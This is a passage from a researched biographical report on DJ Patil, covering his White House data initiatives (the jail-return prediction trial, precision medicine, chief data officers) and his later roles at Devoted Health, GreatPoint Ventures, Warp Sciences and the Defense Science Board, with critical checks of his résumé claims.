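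The team linked jail, police, ambulance and mental health records and trained a model to predict who would return to jail within a year. On past data, 82 of the 100 people it ranked highest returned. That was only 12% better than ranking people by their bookings in the previous year, so most of the gain came from having any usable list.

Between May 2019 and January 2020, the researchers randomly assigned county residents with signs of past mental health or substance problems to extra outreach or to the usual services. A crisis team tried to reach 100 people a month, first by telephone and then at the door. The results for the highest-risk group over the following year were:

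| Outcome | Without extra outreach | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used county mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Average days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 0.08 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the outreach had no effect. Outreach clearly brought more people into care. It is unclear whether it kept them out of jail, because a drop in bookings like this one would be quite likely by chance alone. The pandemic also disrupted policing and ended the home visits partway through. Rodolfa and colleagues also give two conflicting sample sizes, 3,221 people in the text and 1,523 in a table. In related work, the team found that among people who later returned to jail, the uncorrected model selected white people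 at a 50% higher rate than non-white people. Separate cut-offs for each group could remove that gap without making the selections less accurate overall.

The programme continued after the Obama administration under the National Association of Counties, with money from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. *Data-Driven Justice Program Releases Final Reports* describes three pilots that Arnold Ventures began funding in 2018. In Johnson County, Iowa, a different county from the one in the trial, a housing scheme prevented 235 nights in jail in nine months and saved $19,000 in jail costs. The saving is small, and the figures come from the funder's own account, which has no comparison group. The National Association of Counties has since relaunched the programme with new tools.

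The launch fact sheet, reproduced in AISP's *Launching the Data-Driven Justice Initiative*, lists 67 governments. By late 2016 Davis and colleagues counted 120, covering 91 million people. They put the combined total for the two justice programmes at only 94 million because many places had joined both. In December Patil told FedScoop that Data-Driven Justice alone had 138 jurisdictions covering 94 million people, and his résumé lists 141 jurisdictions. The population figures count residents of the places that signed up, far fewer of whom had any contact with the programme.

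### Precision medicine and the Cancer Moonshot

Precision medicine means choosing prevention and treatment according to a person's genes, surroundings and way of life. Doctors already did this for some cancers. To extend it, researchers needed a cohort, a large group of volunteers whose health they could follow. The Precision Medicine Initiative set out to build one. Volunteers would give the National Institutes of Health (NIH) biological samples, genetic data and medical records. With enough volunteers, researchers could look for combinations of genes and habits associated with a disease, including diseases too rare to study in an ordinary trial.

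In his LinkedIn résumé, Patil writes that he "established" both this initiative and the Cancer Moonshot. Obama launched the initiative in January 2015 with $215 million in his proposed budget, according to Scientific American's *First White House Data Chief Discusses His Top Priorities*, and Patil started the next month, so he did not establish it in the plain sense of the word. Nextgov's *Six Months In, White House Data Scientist Reflects on Progress* (2015) reported that NIH led it. A biography from his time in office, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, says only that he was leading its data science efforts, a claim that is much easier to support.

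His main subject was how to share the data without exposing the people in it. The White House issued privacy and trust principles for the initiative, then a security framework. Under the principles, researchers may use the data only for authorised purposes, and volunteers take part in decisions about consent and access. Patil considered the volunteers' role a sharp break with ordinary medical research, where an advocacy group might speak for patients, and he credited Obama with insisting on it. He told Science Friday in 2016 that he expected the principles to guide other biomedical research too.

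NIH renamed the cohort All of Us and aimed to enroll a million people. It opened enrollment to volunteers nationwide in May 2018, more than a year after Patil left government.

The claim that Patil established the Cancer Moonshot is even weaker. Obama announced this effort to speed up cancer research in January 2016 and put Vice President Joe Biden in charge. In his exit interview, Patil described it as a source of new data he wanted to keep working with. He may well have contributed to its data work.

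### Big data, AI and discrimination

The White House began studying the social effects of big data before Patil joined. Obama's staff completed a review in 2014, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014). Further reports on big data and civil rights and on artificial intelligence followed in 2016. Patil described these as joint work, and his own share is hard to separate from that of colleagues such as Ed Felten, a computer scientist who advised the White House.

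He was more specific about the civil rights problem. A landlord may turn someone away because of an eviction record that the applicant cannot challenge. Other people cannot borrow because they have too few financial records for a bank to judge, although different data might show that they are creditworthy. He also worried that software for predicting crime could become an "artificial justification of stop and frisk", the police practice of stopping and searching people in the street. He wanted the public to know which data and methods such programs used.

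He also recommended that every data science course teach ethics as a core subject, and by the end of 2016 he had added security, since anyone who builds a database should know how someone might break into it. His résumé words the recommendation as "All data courses must have ethics & security". In December 2016 he told FedScoop that a good curriculum was among the things he had not had time to achieve.

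### The spread of chief data officers

A chief data officer is responsible for how an agency manages and uses its data. In the summary of his résumé, Patil claims that his efforts led to nearly 40 such posts in the federal government. Further down, he claims that he "helped establish" about 40 posts for chief data officers and chief data scientists.

Federal News Network's *White House hires DJ Patil, jumps into the chief data officer pool* reported in February 2015 that the Transportation Department, the Energy Department and the Federal Communications Commission already had chief data officers before Patil's appointment. Agriculture had an acting one, and Commerce was about to hire one. When Science Friday asked Patil in 2016 for his proudest achievement, he named the spread of data teams and data chiefs through the agencies. Two of his four examples were Transportation and Agriculture.

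The total is also uncertain. In December 2016 Patil told one interviewer that there were over 40 chief data scientists and officers, and another that more than 24 agencies had some kind of data chief. These figures could both be correct if large departments had several. The number grew while he was in office, and recruiting such people was one of his duties, but it is unknown how many agencies appointed them because of him.

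His Data Cabinet is a clearer contribution. It brought the agencies' data chiefs together once a month to compare their work. Most were career civil servants, and Patil expected them to carry on after political appointees like him left.

In January 2019, Trump signed a law that made it compulsory for federal agencies to appoint chief data officers and gave those officers a joint council. The council resembles the Data Cabinet but has a legal basis. Patil had left office two years earlier, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that Congress took the idea from him.

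### After January 2017

Patil left with the Obama administration in January 2017, the date given on his résumé. The White House still used his official titles on 5 January, when it published his speech to new citizens in Dallas, and he had confirmed to Science Friday that his job would end on 20 January. A student newspaper's date of May 2017 is therefore wrong.

Trump appointed no chief data scientist in his first term, according to FedScoop's *White House appoints Denice Ross as US chief data scientist*. The post stayed empty until November 2021, when President Biden's administration appointed Denice Ross, who had worked in the Obama White House and written about the Police Data Initiative there. She focused on breaking federal data down by group to find communities that government programmes were missing. Her deputy, Dominique Duval-Diop, became the third chief data scientist in May 2023,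 as Cate Burgan reported for the trade publication MeriTalk.

It is unclear whether anyone holds the post in late 2026. The law still provides for chief data officers, and the government is still carrying out the 2019 law, but the data itself has become less secure. In FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the ‘Lorax’ approach* (2026), Ross describes her work at the Data Policy Institute, which tracks losses of federal data. The institute has found that dozens of datasets have disappeared under Trump and that the government has removed or altered hundreds of categories of data, often quietly. Ross thinks the loss of government staff who know how to produce the data may be the hardest damage to repair.

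## Devoted Health, venture capital and advisory posts since 2017

In September 2017, eight months after leaving the White House, Patil became head of technology at Devoted Health, a new company that insures older Americans. He moved into venture capital in 2023, and in October 2026 he and three others launched a company that makes and tests molecules for drugmakers. Alongside these jobs, he has held university fellowships and advised the Defense Department.

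### Devoted Health

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Members can let the government pay their medical bills directly or join a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs. More than half now choose the private plans, according to HLTH (2026), a health industry events company.

The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, with more for people who have serious illnesses on record, and the insurer pays for the care. Suppose the payments for one member come to $14,400 a year. If her care costs $12,500 and the insurer spends $1,000 running the plan, it has $900 left. A single hospital stay could cost many times that. The insurer therefore gains by keeping members well, but it can also gain by refusing expensive treatment or by recording as many illnesses as possible.

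Devoted tries to manage its members' care as well as pay for it. According to Emerson Collective, one of the company's investors, Devoted's "Guides" help members with their plans and their care, and its own medical group, Devoted Medical, sees patients at home or remotely and works with their usual doctors. Another investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2018), described a patient who leaves the doctor with new prescriptions, physical therapy to arrange and a diet to change, and has nobody to help her. The firm wanted software and staff to work together on such tasks, and argued that algorithms in health care are only as good as the help they give doctors and patients.

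In his Defense Science Board biography, Patil says he was Devoted's chief technology officer and "an executive on the founding team". He does not claim to be a co-founder, and the accounts that call him one are wrong. In its announcement of new funding, Devoted Health (2026) names two co-founders, the brothers Ed and Todd Park. Ed is chief executive. Todd, the executive chairman, was US Chief Technology Officer before Megan Smith, who was later Patil's superior at the White House.

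He joined Devoted Health's board between 2020 and 2023. In February 2020 his LinkedIn résumé still listed him as head of technology and did not mention a board seat. The Defense Science Board text, from 2023, lists him as a member of the company's board and its former head of technology.

Devoted took on its first members in 2019, so Patil was there while the company built the systems it needed to open. It is unclear which parts he designed, and he did not lead the work alone. *Margaret McKenna*, a profile on the website of GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, credits McKenna with helping to build Devoted's technology and technical operations, starting before the launch. As co-chief technology officer, she leads platform engineering, data science, corporate IT and security.

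Devoted Health grew from fewer than 3,000 members in one state in 2019 to 215,000 in 20 states by April 2025, according to a company brochure. By January 2026 it had over 466,000 in 29 states, 121% more than a year earlier. More than half of those members therefore joined within a single year, long after Patil had stopped running its technology. The systems he worked on may have made this growth possible, but market conditions also contributed. HLTH reports that several smaller insurers gained members that year because of turbulence among the large ones.

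More members do not necessarily mean more profit. Humana, one of the three biggest Medicare Advantage insurers, also expanded for 2026 and expects its earnings per share to fall by about half. Devoted has relied on about $2.64 billion of outside money since 2017, according to *Devoted Health*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Investors valued the company at $13 billion in August 2024.

Medicare rates every plan from one to five stars. In an announcement, Devoted emphasises its best results, such as the 98% of members in rated plans whose plan scored at least four stars on the measure "Health Plan Rating". The overall ratings, listed at the foot of the announcement, are more mixed. Of the 22 contracts rated for 2026, ten have at least four stars, including three with five, and the other twelve have three or three and a half. The contracts may differ greatly in size, so these counts don't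 show what share of members is in a highly rated plan.

On 1 May 2026 the Medicare agency, CMS, notified the company of a fine (*Notice of Imposition of Civil Money Penalty*, 2026). The fine was against the company, not Patil, and covered five of its contracts, two of which had the top rating of five stars.

### Venture capital

Patil had invested in start-ups and advised venture firms for years before he joined one full time. By early 2020 he was advising Venrock. Two of its partners, Bryan Roberts and Bob Kocher, discussed Devoted's founding with Ed Park on the podcast Running Through Walls (2023).

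In February 2023 he became one of three general partners at GreatPoint Ventures, replacing co-founder Ray Lane, who was stepping back. A general partner helps choose a fund's investments and manages them for its investors. GreatPoint had almost finished investing a $450 million fund and was raising another, according to Axios' *DJ Patil, ex-US data scientist, joins venture firm*. Patil said he was most interested in problems that cross fields, such as combining AI with drug discovery or national security. He also said his help to start-ups had not been "scalable" while he worked alone.

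His best-known investment is an early one in Figma, which makes design software. When he joined GreatPoint, Adobe had agreed to buy Figma for $20 billion. The deal collapsed that December, and Figma went public in 2025. Patil has not said publicly how much he invested or made.

He also lists early investments in the ride-hailing company Ola and in several makers of data software, including Confluent, which sells products built around LinkedIn's Kafka. The 2023 list includes Rebellion Defense, which makes software for the military, and Peoplehood. A later version of the biography, on Purdue University's site, has a shorter list of "notable" investments that omits both and adds Tabular. The omissions don't mean that he sold his shares. Because he chose which successes to list, the list can't show how his investments did overall.

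### Warp Sciences

Patil's newest job combines two of the interests he described in 2023. On 22 October 2026, Warp Sciences announced its launch with $215 million from investors, who valued it at $865 million including the new money. *DJ Patil, Manohar Paluri co-found firm to accelerate drug discovery* (Kumar, 2026) names Patil as chief operating officer. His co-founders are chief executive Kevin Weil, who had led OpenAI's science unit; Manohar Paluri, a former vice president in Meta's AI division; and Solomon Reisberg, a medicinal chemist.

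Warp is a contract research organisation, meaning it does laboratory work for drugmakers and does not develop its own drugs. It works on the stage before trials in people. When researchers find a promising molecule, they often have to make hundreds or thousands of variants to improve its effect and reduce its side effects. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* that American companies have long sent much of this work to China, especially to WuXi AppTec, because it is cheaper and faster there. Some now worry about giving Chinese contractors sensitive data. In June 2026, the Pentagon put WuXi on a list of companies it links to China's military, though a judge blocked the decision in August.

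The founders want to bring the work to an automated American laboratory in which each experiment improves the next:

1. Chemists make and test variants while wearing cameras and pressure-sensing gloves.
2. The recordings and results become training data for Warp's own AI models.
3. Better models let robotic arms take over more of the work.
4. The laboratory can then test more molecules and produce more data.

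Weil argues that AI has changed chemistry less than software or mathematics because models have not been trained on enough experimental data. If he is right, a company that continuously produces such data has an advantage. The plan still depends on the automation working, and on customers paying for chemistry before the automation works. Warp had about 20 employees and a laboratory in South San Francisco at its launch, but no public product and no disclosed customer, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026). The valuation therefore reflects what investors expect of the founders and their idea.

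It is unclear whether Patil has left GreatPoint to do this. The launch reports mention his job at Warp and his earlier work at Devoted and the White House, but not the venture firm.

### Public and academic posts

In August 2017 Patil was one of eight members who resigned from the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president on protecting systems such as power and water supplies. In a joint letter they objected to President Trump's response to the violence at a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and to his withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. They also accused him of paying too little attention to cyber threats, which were part of the council's work.

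From April 2018 Patil was a senior fellow at the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard's Kennedy School. He belonged to its projects on cybersecurity and on technology and public purpose, and he taught alongside Ash Carter, who had been Defense Secretary under Obama. The fellowship had ended by 2023.

Patil also worked on Joe Biden's presidential transition after the 2020 election. In his Defense Science Board biography, he calls himself the transition's chief technology officer and writes that he led the development of its technology policies. Axios reported only that he "advised on" the transition, which is compatible with his account but doesn't confirm that he led the policy work.

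More recently, according to Stanford's AI institute, he has been Dean's Senior Fellow at the University of California, Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. He also lists membership of the Board of Visitors of the National Defense University, which educates senior officers and officials.

### The generative AI task force

The under secretary of defense for research and engineering set up a task force on generative AI as a subcommittee of the Defense Science Board. Generative AI produces text, images or other material in response to a prompt. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2023), dated 4 October 2023, the under secretary asked the task force to consider at least four subjects:

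- Which present and future AI technologies suit military use, what the department must do to adopt them, and how it can keep track of private companies' advances.
- Where generative AI is vulnerable in combat, in its reliability and in its security.
- How to secure these systems and stop them causing unintended harm.
- How AI could speed up the development of new technology and make the under secretary's own organisation more efficient.

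Patil led the task force, according to the biography on Purdue's site. The 2023 document does not mention him or name any members. The task force had to report to the full board within 12 months of its start date, and the board would then advise the under secretary. Task force members could not make decisions for the board and had no access to the department's computer networks.

The rules required the board to discuss the findings in public unless the law allowed a closed meeting, but the terms did not require it to publish a report. It is therefore easier to establish that Patil led the task force than what effect his leadership had. He has not said publicly what the task force recommended or how the department responded.

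An adviser who also invests in national security companies could have a conflict of interest. Patil disclosed his stake in Rebellion Defense in his biography on the board's site, and the terms of reference apply federal conflict of interest law to all members. Nothing suggests he broke that law. But the department wanted to learn what private companies were building, and the people who know that best often own part of those companies.

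Patil has probably lost his seat on the Defense Science Board, unless he received an exemption or a new appointment. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the removal of everyone on the department's advisory committees whom neither the president nor Congress had appointed, and the order appears to cover the board. *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025) reports that the deputy secretary could keep people whose work was necessary for national security. The department did not say whom it had kept. Patil's 2025 Purdue biography still calls him a member, but it may be out of date.

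### Views on data ethics and AI

Patil's fullest statement on ethics is *Ethics and Data Science* (2018), a short O'Reilly book he wrote with Mike Loukides, an editor at the publisher, and the data scientist Hilary Mason. They argue that an oath or code of conduct achieves little until it becomes part of daily work, so they propose a checklist like the ones surgical teams use. Before releasing a product, a team would ask how someone could abuse it, whether the training data is fair and representative, and whether the team can shut it down if it behaves badly.

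The comparison with surgery is limited. A nurse can count the sponges and get a definite answer, but people disagree about what makes data fair, and a team under pressure to release its product can tick the fairness item too easily. Patil and his coauthors partly anticipate this by proposing that any member of a team be able to stop the work, as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can. That gives the checklist some force if managers accept the delay.

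Patil returned to these subjects at a Georgetown University panel on 4 November, almost certainly in 2025. The student newspaper The Hoya did not give the year in its report, but it referred to data breaches in 2024 and to Trump's first term, and described Patil as a partner at GreatPoint without mentioning Warp.

He argued there that AI companies need diverse teams because someone has to notice a blind spot and say so. He said a company that deliberately goes without such teams will either harm somebody or build something that is "going to fundamentally lose in the market". His market claim is the weaker one, since the people a product harms are often not the people who buy it. A defendant, for example, has no say when a county buys software that estimates whether defendants are safe to release.

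His claim about harm is more persuasive, but a diverse team still has to measure its results, as the Johnson County researchers did when they checked their jail model for racial bias.

Patil said legislation had largely failed to prevent the misuse of data. He favoured partnerships between government and large businesses, and he told students to join these companies and "try to make change from within". He wanted protection for whistleblowers so that employees could speak out.

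Patil's own experience gives some reason to doubt this advice. The discouraged analysts he met before reorganising LinkedIn's data group could not get companies to act even on ordinary findings. An employee with an ethical objection has a harder task, because addressing the objection may cost the company money. Whistleblower protection would help, but stopping employers from punishing people who speak out usually requires legislation. Patil's proposal therefore depends on legislation, which he considers largely ineffective.

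Lisa Singh, who chairs Georgetown's computer science department, was also on the panel. She was shocked by how much detail companies hold about people and asked what would happen if it reached the wrong hands. She wanted universities to teach ethics throughout their computing courses rather than in a separate class. Patil had recommended something similar in the White House, but neither of them explained how a well-trained graduate should overrule an employer.

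Patil said developers should begin by sitting down with the people their technology will affect and asking them what would make their lives different tomorrow. These conversations can reveal problems that don't appear in a company's data, but developers who meet only willing users may still miss the people with the most to lose.

### Crisis Text Line and honours

Patil was a founding board member of Crisis Text Line, a charity that offers support by text message to people in distress. He served from 2012 until he entered the White House in February 2015, returned in August 2017, and was still on the board in February 2020.

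His most important honour is the Department of Defense Medal for Distinguished Public Service, which he received from Ash Carter. It is the department's highest award for private citizens, political appointees and others outside its career workforce. Patil describes it as the highest honour the department gives a civilian, which is right for someone in his position, but career employees have a separate top award, the Distinguished Civilian Service Award.

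He attributes the medal to his work in national security without naming a particular achievement. Under that heading in his résumé, he writes that he helped to establish two Pentagon organisations, both of which Carter created as Defense Secretary. The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental brought technology companies' products to the military, and the Defense Digital Service recruited technologists to work on the department's software.

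The World Economic Forum named Patil a Young Global Leader, a title it gives to people under 40 it considers promising. The year on his résumé is "2104", evidently a misprint for 2014. He is also a member of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research organisation. He appears in two books by Michael Lewis, *The Fifth Risk* and *The Premonition*. Most of the other honours on the résumé are places in press rankings, including a list of the world's seven most powerful data scientists.
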